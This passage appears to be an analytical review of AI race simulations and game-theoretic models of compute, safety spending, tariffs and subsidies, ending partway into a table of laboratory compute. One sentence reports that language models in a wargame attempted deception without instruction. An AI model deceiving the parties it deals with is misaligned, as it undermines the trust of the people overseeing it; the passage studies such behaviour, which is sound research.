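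AI changes this calculation because China might gain from an invasion even if it captures no working plants. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, since it would cut off the West's supply of new AI chips. The critic's question about trading the island for a chip supply doesn't address this possibility. A government that already wants Taiwan, and believes it is losing a race to build advanced AI, might attack sooner to stop its rival's growth. The strength of that incentive depends on how many chips the rival already has and how soon the government expects the race to end.

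Players in Energy Siege thought that a fall in chip production was the most likely trigger for wider intervention by other countries. The Taiwan team in the CNAS game refused to let leading-edge plants move abroad because it feared that the United States would then have less reason to come to the island's aid. Martin and colleagues recommend moving some production away from Taiwan, arguing that the United States would be more willing to support the island if a war did not threaten the US economy with a depression. An exercise could test both predictions by running the same crisis twice, once with nearly all the advanced plants in Taiwan and once with half of them abroad.

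## The AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation, which counts every purchase

*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) describes a game in which language models play all the roles. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's chat model plays DeepSeek, and each turn covers one year. Software keeps the accounts, so a company that buys compute has less money afterwards and leaves less compute for others. Because the players are models, the designer can change one number and run the game again. Running the same crisis twice with people normally takes two groups, who will differ in ways the designer never intended.

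The designers call the simulation a proof of concept. They built it in an incubator announced as an eight-week programme in *Apply now to the Sentient Futures Project Incubator* (Sentient Futures, Chapman and colleagues, 2025).

In DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L's game, the United States and China also have resources, but no player controls them. Their compute grows by a fixed rule, and a panel of models updates their attitudes each year. Neither government can respond to a company's move with a new export control, so a designer who wants one has to schedule it before the game starts. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), another simulation with language models in the roles, has a model play the regulator.

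### Resources and limits

The rules track five quantities:

| Quantity | Who has it | Range | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Countries and companies | At most 5,000 for both countries together | Brings companies income and adds to their score |
| Capital | Countries and companies | 0 to 100 | Pays for compute |
| Influence | Countries and companies | 0 to 100 | Multiplies the income from compute |
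| Supply chain robustness | Countries | 0 to 1 | Makes compute cheaper when high and dearer when low |
| Infrastructure buildout | Countries | A whole number | Sets how much compute a country adds each year |

Companies buy compute from their own country's pool, but AI can use only half of the pool in the United States and four-fifths in China. If the two countries reach their combined limit of 5,000 units, with 4,100 in the United States and 900 in China, the three American companies can hold 2,050 units between them, or about 683 each. DeepSeek, the only Chinese company, can hold 720. It can therefore be the largest single company if it can afford its full allowance, even though China has less than a quarter as much compute as the United States.

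DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L express the limit of 5,000 in H200 equivalents. The H200 is an Nvidia chip with about the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. If one unit were one chip, all the compute in both countries would fit into a single modest data centre. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts AI compute in October 2025 at 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States and 231,000 in China, and even these figures look low compared with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone. Each unit would have to represent at least 260 chips for the limit to cover the two countries' combined total.

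The designers give no such conversion when they explain the rules. The starting values are in a configuration file that comes with the code. The designers based the values for compute and capital on earlier research. For influence, they used numbers of users and data from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They also consulted language models about the values, which they expect experts could improve.

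The size of a unit wouldn't matter much if every price and limit used the same scale, but how close the game starts to the limit does matter. If the two countries began with 1,000 units and grew 2.25-fold a year, the rate Dean forecast for the world, they would reach the limit of 5,000 in about two years. After that, further construction would add nothing.

### One year of play

Each turn, a company can take up to two of seven actions. It can buy compute, speed up its country's infrastructure, invest capital, build its own influence, reduce a rival's influence, publish a narrative or lobby its government. The last two change scores for time horizon, transparency, risk tolerance and democratic tendency, which describe the outlook of each company and country. These scores run from 0 to 100 and move by at most five points a turn.

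At the start of each year, the national pools grow and any event the designer scheduled takes place. Each model then writes out its reasoning and proposes actions without seeing the others' proposals. A jury of three models checks each proposal against the rules and the company's description. If the jury objects, the company can revise its proposal twice before it loses the turn. The software carries out the approved actions and pays the companies their income. Finally, one jury scores the state of the world and each company's conduct, and another updates the countries' outlooks.

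The software also limits purchases and doesn't let capital fall below zero. This was sensible because the first models the designers used as judges were poor at the arithmetic. Newer models don't have this problem. The software can work out what a purchase costs and how much compute it adds, whereas in Contrary Sim a language model has to judge what a $15 billion chip programme achieves.

For example, suppose the United States has 1,000 units of compute and adds 100 at the start of the year. Half of the 1,100, or 550, is open to AI. If the three American companies already hold 450, they can buy 100 more. If they ask for 80, 60 and 40, a total of 180, the software cuts each request to 55.6 per cent of the amount requested.

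The table shows companies A, B and C through that year. The figures are invented, except for the half share and the rule for cutting requests. In this example, a unit costs 0.25 of capital, and income is influence times compute, divided by 1,000.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at the start | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| Capital at the start | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Compute requested | 80 | 60 | 40 |
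| Compute received | 44.4 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| Compute at the end | 244.4 | 183.3 | 122.2 |
| Influence | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Income for the year | 14.7 | 8.2 | 3.7 |

Cutting requests in proportion gives companies a reason to exaggerate. If C asked for 80 units instead of 40, it would receive 36.4, and A and B would lose 14.1 units between them. C could afford 36.4 units but not 80, so exaggerating works only if the software checks C's capital against the final bill rather than the request. If it checks the request, a company's share of scarce compute depends on how much money it has. If it checks only the final bill, every company should ask for as much as the limit on purchases per turn allows, and the three will end up with equal shares. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L don't specify which check they use.

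DeepSeek never has this problem. It is the only company in China, so nobody competes with it for the Chinese pool.

### Income from compute

A starts with twice as much compute as C and has twice the influence, so it earns four times as much. An extra point of influence also adds twice as much to A's earnings as to C's, because it multiplies twice as much compute.

A company receives this income automatically, without using either of its two actions. Investing capital uses an action and earns 10 per cent in the next turn. If A invested all 20 of its capital, it would earn 2, compared with the 14.7 it receives from its compute.

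It is fairer to compare what each company gains by spending a little more on compute. At a price of 0.25, one more unit earns A 0.06 a year, a return of 24 per cent. B gets 18 per cent and C gets 12. All three beat the 10 per cent return on invested capital, though C only just does. Unlike an investment, however, compute cannot be turned back into money, because none of the seven actions lets a company sell it. A would need just over four years to earn back the price, and C more than eight. Neither would do so in a three-year game, so they would buy compute mainly because it counts towards their score.

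The advantage carries over into the next year. The American pool grows by another 100 units, but only half of these are open to AI. The companies have already filled their previous allowance, so they can buy only 50 units between them. If each asks for all it can afford, A gets 25, B gets 16 and C gets 9. A's share of the new compute rises from 44 to 51 per cent.

Several rules work against this. The limit on purchases per turn may prevent A from spending all its money, capital can't rise above 100, and rivals can attack A's influence. The game multiplies influence by compute, so a company with 20 units of compute and an influence of 80 earns exactly as much as one with 80 units and an influence of 20. This hides a real difference between having too few chips and having too few customers. A real company with a popular model and too few chips has to turn customers away, while one with idle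 chips and no customers earns nothing.

### Data centres and power

Infrastructure buildout represents the electricity grid and data centres that new compute needs. Companies can raise it, but the benefit goes to the national pool. If an American company raises annual growth by 20 units, half of these are available for AI. If the three American companies share that half equally, the one that acted gains about 3 units a year. The same action by DeepSeek would add 16 units a year to a pool that only DeepSeek can buy from.

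Each American company therefore has good reason to leave the work to the others, and whichever does it uses one of its two actions. Part of this problem exists outside the game, since real power lines and grid reforms can help every company in a region. But a company that builds its own data centre normally decides who uses it. A more realistic rule might give the builder first claim on most of the new capacity and put the rest in the national pool.

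The benefit of raising growth also depends on the length of the game. The pools grow at the start of each turn, before the companies act, so an action in the first year has no effect until the second. Raising growth by 20 units in the first year adds 40 units to the pool by the end of a three-year game and 180 by the end of a ten-year game. Ignoring infrastructure may therefore be a good strategy for a model in a three-year game.

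The one-turn delay is at the short end of Epoch AI's estimate of one to two years for a new data centre. The game also has no queue of unfinished projects, so a company can't commit to a site and regret it a year later.

### Tariffs and nationalisation

The simulation has four scenarios. One has no shocks. In another, a breakthrough in understanding how AI models work changes what companies expect of each other. The other two affect resources directly.

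In the tariff scenario, sweeping tariffs on AI hardware reduce supply chain robustness and so raise the price of compute. Suppose the price doubles to 0.5 in the year described above. With the same capital, A, B and C can now afford 40, 30 and 20 units. The pool has room for 100, so they all get what they ask for, and capital now limits their purchases instead of room in the pool. Total purchases fall from 100 to 90, but spending rises from 25 to 45.

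The tariff also changes which companies should buy. The return on another unit halves to 12 per cent for A, 9 for B and 6 for C, so only A still earns more from compute than the 10 per cent it would get by investing. A tariff that raises the price equally for everyone can therefore leave the largest company as the only one better off buying.

Players can't repair the supply chain or prepare for the shock, because robustness changes only through scheduled events. Robustness also affects only the price of compute. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L report patterns like those Gruetzemacher and colleagues described in Intelligence Rising, including supply disruptions that slow AI without stopping it. But a shock that only raises the price of compute will rarely stop a company that still has money. The language models' training data may also have included descriptions of Intelligence Rising, which makes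 the agreement between the two games less impressive.

In the nationalisation scenario, the American government takes over part of the country's compute and China puts its companies under state oversight. A designer could represent the American takeover by lowering the share of the pool open to companies. If that share fell from 50 to 40 per cent in the example, the companies could hold only 440 of the 450 units they already have. The designer must then decide whether they lose the other 10 units or keep them and buy nothing that year. Companies should buy early if they expect to keep their units, and save their money if they expect to lose them.

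The designers observed that nationalisation encouraged companies to consolidate their resources, while the breakthrough encouraged openness. They give no comparable result for the tariffs.

### How the score affects the race

Each company gets a resource score in which compute, capital and influence count almost equally (0.34, 0.33 and 0.33). A jury gives it a separate alignment score from 0 to 100 for its conduct that year. The final score combines the two, with weights that the designers can change:

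overall score = resource weight × resource score + alignment weight × alignment score

Suppose one company buys all the compute it can and ends with scores of 70 for resources and 50 for alignment. A more restrained company scores 55 and 80. If resources have a weight of 0.8 and alignment 0.2, the first company wins 66 to 60. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it loses 70 to 58. The two would tie if resources had a weight of two-thirds.

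DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L found that the weights strongly influenced outcomes and changed the models' strategies. A heavier weight on resources favoured buying compute and investing capital, while more weight on alignment rewarded honest messages, reasoning that matched a company's actions, and restraint in the race for compute.

This shows that the models responded to what they were being scored on, but not how hard real companies would compete for compute, since nobody knows which weights would describe a real company. The designers suggest adjusting the weights to suit each scenario. That is reasonable for exploring possibilities, but anyone who changes the weights and the scenario together can't tell which one changed the companies' behaviour.

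The weights also affect whether a win can count as dominant. The designers call a win dominant if the winner's final score is at least twice the runner-up's, and they never saw one. If the weights add up to one, no score can exceed 100, so a dominant win is impossible whenever the runner-up has more than 50. One company could control most of the American compute without its win counting as dominant.

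### Dozens of three-year runs

The designers ran the three-year game dozens of times, far more often than most organisers can with human players. But they split these runs among four scenarios and also varied the score weights and model versions. If each scenario had ten runs, for example, and companies consolidated resources in seven of the nationalisation runs, the true rate of consolidation could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L publish no such counts. They call their analysis preliminary and want more and longer runs before drawing firm conclusions.

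Three turns also leave little time for anything to develop. Each company takes at most six actions, and its outlook scores can move by no more than fifteen points. If a shock arrives in the second year, the companies have two turns to respond.

A short game may also change how the models play. The design loosely follows the nuclear crisis simulation in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), where three language models played 21 games against each other or against copies of themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. The samples are small, but the reversal is large enough to suggest that a model's behaviour over three years might not continue over ten.

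Runs in which companies sent each other messages scored higher on world prosperity. Each company could send about 375 words a turn, and the players were always truthful about their actions. The result may not hold if companies can lie about how much compute they intend to buy, and Payne found that models attempted deception without being told to. Companies that were already inclined to cooperate may also have been more likely to send messages. Turning messaging off in a random half of the runs would help show whether it raised the scores itself.

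Claude consistently improved most on its starting position. This doesn't mean Anthropic would win a real race, because a company that starts with little has more room to improve, and the designers also found that newer models did better than older ones. The juries also complicate the comparison, because each includes Claude, GPT and Gemini but not DeepSeek, so three of the four players are judged partly by a version of their own model. Even so, DeepSeek surprised the designers by consistently becoming more open and democratic than its description implied. They don't know why, but they suspect the simulation may encourage aligned behaviour.

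The models also may not choose as people would. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models adopt extreme policies in simplified AI races, while people's choices vary more, so even a thousand runs with the same four models would not replace a varied group of human players.

### No compute for safety research

None of the seven actions assigns compute to safety research, starts a training run or releases a model, so companies never develop any AI. The compute they own both earns money and counts towards their score. They don't face the hard choice described earlier about how to divide compute between capability research, safety research and deployment.

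A company can raise its alignment score by being honest or by buying less compute, which has a disadvantage, but it can't set aside some of its chips to test its models. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a written scenario from the AI Futures Project, a worried company raises the share of its compute devoted to safety from 4 to 9 per cent. For company A, which has 244 units, the same increase would move about 12 units to safety, but the rules don't allow this.

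A new action could fix this by letting a company reserve compute that earns no income and doesn't count towards its resource score. If A reserved 24 units, it would give up about 1.5 of capital a year. The designer would also need to decide what the company gets in return, perhaps a lower chance of an accident. Unless safety research reduces some danger in the game, a company's only reason within the game to do it would be to please the jury.

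### Worn-out chips and missing electricity

Chips in the simulation also never wear out, which makes it much too cheap for the leader to stay ahead. If a fifth of them wore out each year and new chips could use the same buildings and power, the three companies would start the year with 360 working units instead of 450, leaving room for 190 more. They could then buy all 180 units they asked for. Company A would finish with 240 units, almost the same as before, but it would have spent 20 of capital instead of 11, and half of its purchases would only replace chips it had lost.

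That calculation assumes that an old chip's place in the data centre remains available. The rules can't represent this directly, because compute stands for both chips and electricity. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L expect electricity to limit the United States and chips to limit China, but the game treats both as a shortage of compute.

Suppose the United States has enough chips to run 100 units of compute but enough power for only 40, while China has the reverse. Both can run 40 units, so the game would show them as equal. If each then received chips for another 30 units, China could run 70 and the United States would still run 40. Adding power for 30 units would instead help only the United States. Because the game uses only one number for compute, it would raise both countries to 70 in either case.

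The designers considered counting chips and electricity separately but left this out of the first version, and they list chip wear among their planned improvements. Separate counts would also make the two existing shocks more informative. A tariff on hardware could then raise the price of chips without affecting power, and it would hurt a company with spare electricity more than one with chips already waiting for a grid connection.

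## A mathematical model of rivals who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a mathematical model of rivals racing to build a powerful and possibly dangerous AI system. Each rival buys compute once and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. Companies in the AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation can also buy compute, but they can't spend any of it on safety research.

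Jensen and colleagues calculate how perfectly self-interested rivals would play this game, without having anyone play it. They then change the price of compute to see whether the race becomes safer. They are thinking of a government or cloud company that can influence the price.

### From compute to winning and disaster

A rival buys X units of compute at a price of r each. It uses Xₛ units for safety and Xₚ for performance:

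X = Xₛ + Xₚ

Performance p depends on the compute used for it:

p = B × Xₚ^β

B measures how good the rival is at turning compute into performance, and β sets how quickly the returns diminish. If β is 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the performance.

Safety s depends on both uses:

s = A × Xₛ^α ÷ p^θ

A and α play the same role for safety as B and β do for performance. The exponent θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If θ is 0, performance does not affect safety. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the safety that a given amount of compute produces, and if θ is 2, that safety falls to a quarter. θ can be negative when a product has to be safe to perform well, which may be true of self-driving cars.

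A rival's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's performance:

q = p ÷ (sum of all rivals' p)

The safety figure s is the odds that a rival avoids causing a disaster, so the rival's chance of avoiding one is s ÷ (1 + s). Odds of 19 to 1, for example, mean a 95 per cent chance. In the main version of the model, each rival can independently cause a disaster. The chance that none of them does, σ, is the product of their individual chances of avoiding one, so it is 90.25 per cent for two rivals at 95 per cent each. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one with the same two rivals is 95 per cent.

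The winner receives a prize worth 1 and the others receive nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each rival loses d. In the main version, a rival's expected payoff is therefore:

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − rX

### When compute gets cheaper

Jensen and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no rival could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. Their program starts with a guess, works out each rival's best reply to the others, and repeats this until the choices stop changing.

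In equilibrium, a rival buys compute for each use until one more unit would cost as much as it gains. In the main version, this gives two conditions:

rXₛ = ασ(q + d) × own risk

rXₚ = βσ[q(1 − q) − θ(q + d) × own risk]

A rival's own risk is the chance that it causes a disaster, 1 ÷ (1 + s). The first line means a rival spends more on safety when its own system is more dangerous, because more risk is left to remove. In the second line, q(1 − q) is largest when two rivals are level, so a close race encourages spending on performance. The term with θ subtracts the harm that extra performance does to safety.

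For a worked example, take two identical rivals with α and β both at 0.5, the values Jensen and colleagues use to illustrate the effect of prices. The other numbers are invented: r is 0.001, d is 0.5, B is 1, θ is 2 and A is 270.75. In equilibrium, each rival uses 22.56 units for safety and 67.69 for performance. With these exponents, p² equals Xₚ, so:

s = 270.75 × √22.56 ÷ 67.69 = 19

Each rival's own risk is then 5 per cent, and both conditions hold. Safety spending is 0.5 × 0.9025 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.02256, which buys 22.56 units. Performance spending is 0.5 × 0.9025 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.06769, which buys 67.69 units.

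If the price of compute halves, each rival can buy twice as much for the same money. If a rival doubled both uses, the extra safety compute would multiply its odds by √2, but the extra performance would halve them. The odds would fall from 19 to 13.4, and its own risk would rise to 6.9 per cent. At that level of risk, safety compute is worth more to the rival and performance compute is worth less, so it moves some compute to safety. This brings the odds back up to 16.3, still below the original 19.

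The table compares this case with one where θ is 0.5 and A is set to about 12.7, so that both cases start with the same risk. Figures are rounded.

| | θ = 2, full price | θ = 2, half price | θ = 0.5, full price | θ = 0.5, half price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units for safety | 22.6 | 51.4 | 22.6 | 40.8 |
| Units for performance | 67.7 | 119.2 | 101.5 | 207.7 |
| Total bought | 90.3 | 170.5 | 124.1 | 248.5 |
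| Share for safety | 25% | 30% | 18% | 16% |
| Chance of a disaster | 9.8% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 8.7% |

When θ is 2, cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous, even though both rivals devote a larger share of their compute to safety. When θ is 0.5, cheaper compute makes the race safer, even though that share falls. The share of a laboratory's compute that goes to safety research is therefore a poor measure of how safe the laboratory is, unless we also know how much harder its systems have become to control.

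When θ is 2, cheaper compute also lowers each rival's expected payoff, from 0.312 to 0.302, because neither gains an advantage over the other and both face more risk.

Jensen and colleagues' first claim is that, for identical rivals, a higher price makes the race safer if and only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. In the example this threshold is 1, and when θ is exactly 1, halving the price makes each rival buy twice as much compute but doesn't change safety. The paper's introduction states the condition the other way round, but the formal claim, its derivation and the example all agree.

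A tariff that raises the price of chips, like the one in the AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation, could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, so we can't use the model to predict which. Jensen and colleagues also haven't strictly proved the claims. They checked them at a large but finite number of parameter values.

### A subsidy for one rival

So far both rivals have paid the same price for compute, but Jensen and colleagues also let the government or cloud company charge them different prices. Their second claim is that, as long as a disaster would leave the rivals worse off, a large enough discount for one of them can make the chance of a disaster as small as one likes. A smaller discount can make a disaster more likely.

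Continuing the example with θ at 2, suppose only the second rival gets a discount:

| Second rival's price | Its chance of winning | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 50% | 9.8% |
| One half | 57% | 10.3% |
| One tenth | 70% | 10.6% |
| One hundredth | 81% | 9.1% |
| One thousandth | 88% | 7.0% |

With a modest discount, the second rival buys more performance and its system becomes more dangerous, while the first is still close enough to compete. With an enormous discount, the first rival has little chance of winning and cuts back. The second no longer needs much more performance, so it uses its cheap compute for safety. At a thousandth of the price, it buys about 25,400 units and puts 94 per cent of them into safety.

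At the normal price those units would cost about 25 times what the prize is worth to the winner, and whoever pays for the subsidy would have to cover nearly all of that. The figure depends on the invented numbers, but the model assigns no cost to the subsidy, so it can't show whether the extra safety is worth the money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models AI providers and the firms that buy their systems, and it does take the cost of subsidies into account. In that model, subsidies raise both safety investment and profits but require public funds, while audits and fines raise safety investment without public funds but reduce profits.

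The claim also depends on a fixed prize. If a rival gains from a more capable system even without competition, it may keep buying performance after the others have fallen far behind. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the claim is not strictly true in that case.

### Who should receive a moderate subsidy

If the subsidy can't be enormous, it matters who gets it. Jensen and colleagues model a half-price subsidy in a contest between two rivals, one of which gets twice as much performance as the other from the same compute.

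Suppose first that either rival can cause a disaster. When θ is low, the subsidy does more good if it goes to the less productive rival. Both rivals are willing to invest in safety anyway, and narrowing the gap gives the weaker one less reason to cut corners. When θ is high, both are reluctant to invest in safety, and the subsidy should go to the more productive rival, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on that rival. At still higher values of θ, subsidising neither is the safest policy in the paper's illustration.

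If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive rival is better whenever θ is above −1. A government therefore needs to know whether a laboratory that loses the race can still do great harm. It probably can if it has trained a model almost as capable as the winner's.

Subsidising the more cautious rival isn't always the right choice. Caution can mean believing that safety is expensive to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rivals disagree strongly enough about how expensive safety is, the subsidy should go to the one that thinks it is more expensive. If they disagree only a little, subsidising that rival can reduce safety.

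Caution can also mean expecting a disaster to be worse, in which case it is often better to subsidise the less worried rival. That rival cuts corners on safety when it is behind but feels less pressure to do so when it is ahead. The more worried rival is less willing to sacrifice safety even if it falls behind, so it needs help less. A team playing a government would probably find this hard to accept, since it means giving chips to the more reckless company.

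### What rivals know about each other

All these results assume that the rivals know the rules and one another's abilities. Real laboratories can only estimate how much compute their competitors have and what they can do with it.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft that shares two authors with the compute-pricing paper, compares races where rivals' abilities are public, private or unknown. When abilities are made public, rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first when a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory. When luck matters more, public information is often safer.

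In Jensen and colleagues' formula, a 10 per cent lead in performance raises a rival's chance of winning only from 50 to 52 per cent. Hiding abilities might therefore make the race in their model more dangerous, but the two papers use different formulas for the contest, and nobody has tested hidden abilities in that model.

### Can compute buy safety?

There is a lot of evidence that neural networks improve predictably as compute increases. Jensen and colleagues assume that safety research follows a similar law, but acknowledge that far less research supports this. They rely on results from some AI safety benchmarks, which may have little bearing on controlling a system more capable than any that existed in 2023.

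*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes the opposite, that safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed however much the two firms spend. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, so the firms can protect themselves only by slowing down. In this model, cheaper compute would not improve safety, and a laboratory that moved half its chips to safety research would benefit only because it had fewer left for capability research.

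*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) takes a position between these two. In its model, half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. Quadrupling that share therefore makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. Knowledge gained during a delay also makes every later system safer.

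In Gan's model, three laboratories begin with 50 per cent of their compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project. If a rule makes them all put 25 per cent into safety, they raise capability research to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 per cent. If the rule also set a common limit on capability research, the chance would be 4.1 per cent.

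Gan uses this to argue that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. But 25 and 75 add up to 100, so the laboratories in this result have stopped serving customers, which they can do because revenue from customers doesn't enter their payoffs. A real company that did this would soon run short of money for chips, so Gan's model probably exaggerates how far laboratories would speed up. Jensen and colleagues also leave out customers, so their model can't show how deployment pays for later purchases.

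### One decision instead of many turns

All rivals in the compute-pricing model choose once, at the same time. A rival therefore can't change course if it sees that it is losing, and it can't leave safety until the end, as human players of Intelligence Rising often did.

In the simplified race in *Humans Are More Diverse*, each company chooses between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development advances it by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Every unsafe choice adds to the chance that the company loses everything at the end.

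*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the equilibria of such a race between two companies, each either always safe or always unsafe. If an always-unsafe company has less than a 51.5 per cent chance of losing everything, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Above 92.1 per cent, both are safe. In between, either outcome can last, because each company does best by doing what the other does. The finding in the title suggests that a company may start carefully and become reckless only when it sees a rival ahead, which a model with a single decision cannot include.

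In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also change speed at any time. They race when the risk is low, but permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint can be equilibria. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. A one-turn model can't include a rival's response, which may be the main reason a laboratory would agree to slow down.

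### A limited supply of chips

Jensen and colleagues also let each rival buy as much compute as it likes at the price it faces. Unlike in the AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation, one rival's purchase never leaves less for another. If chips are scarce, a subsidy might only let one laboratory outbid the others, leaving the total amount of compute unchanged.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry uses more of it for speed and the danger grows. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources may leave room for more safety work, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers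 work. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger.

This adds another condition to Jensen and colleagues' first claim. They argue that the effect of cheaper compute depends on how hard it is to make capable systems safe, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that the effect of extra resources depends on how many firms are racing. A government deciding whether to restrict chips might need to know both.

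### Countries that choose between cooperation and sabotage

Models of countries often leave out compute. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, Root (2026) models the United States and China as choosing between cooperation and sabotage, with economic growth as the payoff. Growth is highest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike, all of which make the rivalry worse. But cumulative dangers such as misuse and loss of control can create conditions for cooperation. Root does not add compute or investment to the model.

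An earlier RAND model, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), comes a little closer to a choice about resources. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated programme, and it can always accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. This choice is like dividing resources between performance and safety, but with only two options. Countries tend to accelerate when they expect to gain more from being first than they lose through the added danger. If the danger outweighs that gain, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

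A game designer could connect these models to a count of chips. In a game based on Root's model, sabotage could destroy part of a rival's compute stock, and cooperation could include a limit on new purchases. The players would then have to decide how much to destroy or give up, as well as whether to sabotage or cooperate.

### An allocation rule for a game

The formulas by Jensen and colleagues are simple enough for a printed table. With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 2, a designer could use two rules. A laboratory's odds of avoiding a disaster are 20 (an invented number) times the square root of its safety units, divided by its performance units. Its chance of winning is the square root of its performance units, divided by the sum of that square root across all laboratories.

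Suppose two laboratories have 10 units each, and the rival puts 4 into safety and 6 into performance. The other laboratory's choices look like this:

| Safety units | Performance units | Chance of winning | Chance it causes no disaster | Chance neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 55% | 69% | 60% |
| 4 | 6 | 50% | 87% | 76% |
| 5 | 5 | 48% | 90% | 78% |
| 6 | 4 | 45% | 92% | 80% |

A player who moves three units from safety to performance raises their chance of winning by 5 percentage points and everyone's risk of disaster by 16. If each laboratory would lose half the prize's value in a disaster, the best choice in whole units is 5 for safety and 5 for performance. The designer can compare this with what players choose. If they keep putting 1 unit into safety and 9 into performance, they are taking more risk than the payoffs justify, perhaps because they care more about beating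 the other team than about their own score. The study of Intelligence Rising could rarely separate players' attitudes from the incentives in this way.

The designer would need to decide what carries over if the rule is used for several turns. Performance and safety knowledge can accumulate, but players can't save unused computing time. If the only roll for disaster comes at the end, players can leave safety until the last turn, while a roll every turn makes them spend compute on it throughout the game. Deployment could be a third use of compute, bringing in money for the next turn's purchases.

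The designer must also choose θ, for which there is no good real-world figure. The designer could secretly draw it from several values before the game and give players only rough evidence of it, such as the results of safety tests they have paid for. A team playing a government would then have to decide whether to subsidise or restrict chips before it knew whether cheaper compute made the race safer.

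## How the games' quantities compare with real chips, power and money

Researchers have estimated most of the quantities in these games, but nobody has measured how quickly AI systems become harder to make safe. Researchers usually count chips in H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip by comparing how many 8-bit calculations it and an Nvidia H100 can do per second. The comparison uses theoretical speeds, but actual speed also depends on memory, networks and software, so the same number of H100 equivalents can do more useful work in one data centre than in another.

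### The world's stock of chips

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the total at 17.1 million. A game that starts with every chip sold already running could therefore give players up to two-thirds more compute than was really available.

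Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a slower rate of 2.6-fold for a recent year. Even at the slower rate, a stock of 20 million would grow to about 135 million by the end of 2027, so the forecast of 100 million behind the AI Futures Project exercise looks cautious, if anything.

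The amount of compute sold each quarter is growing too, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Any rule that adds a fixed amount each turn is therefore unrealistic. In the AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation, a country adds the same number of units every year unless a company speeds it up. A country that starts with 1,000 units and adds 1,600 a year has 4,200 after two years, whereas it would have 6,760 if its stock grew 2.6-fold a year.

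Intelligence Rising has a similar problem. A successful paper adds one point to a team's research capacity whatever the size of the team, while the world's compute would grow almost sevenfold over a two-year turn. The points make more sense as a measure of a team's strength relative to its rivals than as a count of chips.

Supply can also jump within a single turn. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's own AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. A game with quarterly turns could treat that as a favourable shock for Google, but with two-year turns it would be indistinguishable from ordinary growth.

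### Owners and users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading laboratories used in December 2025. The last column compares each figure with a world total of 16 million.

| Laboratory | Millions of H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
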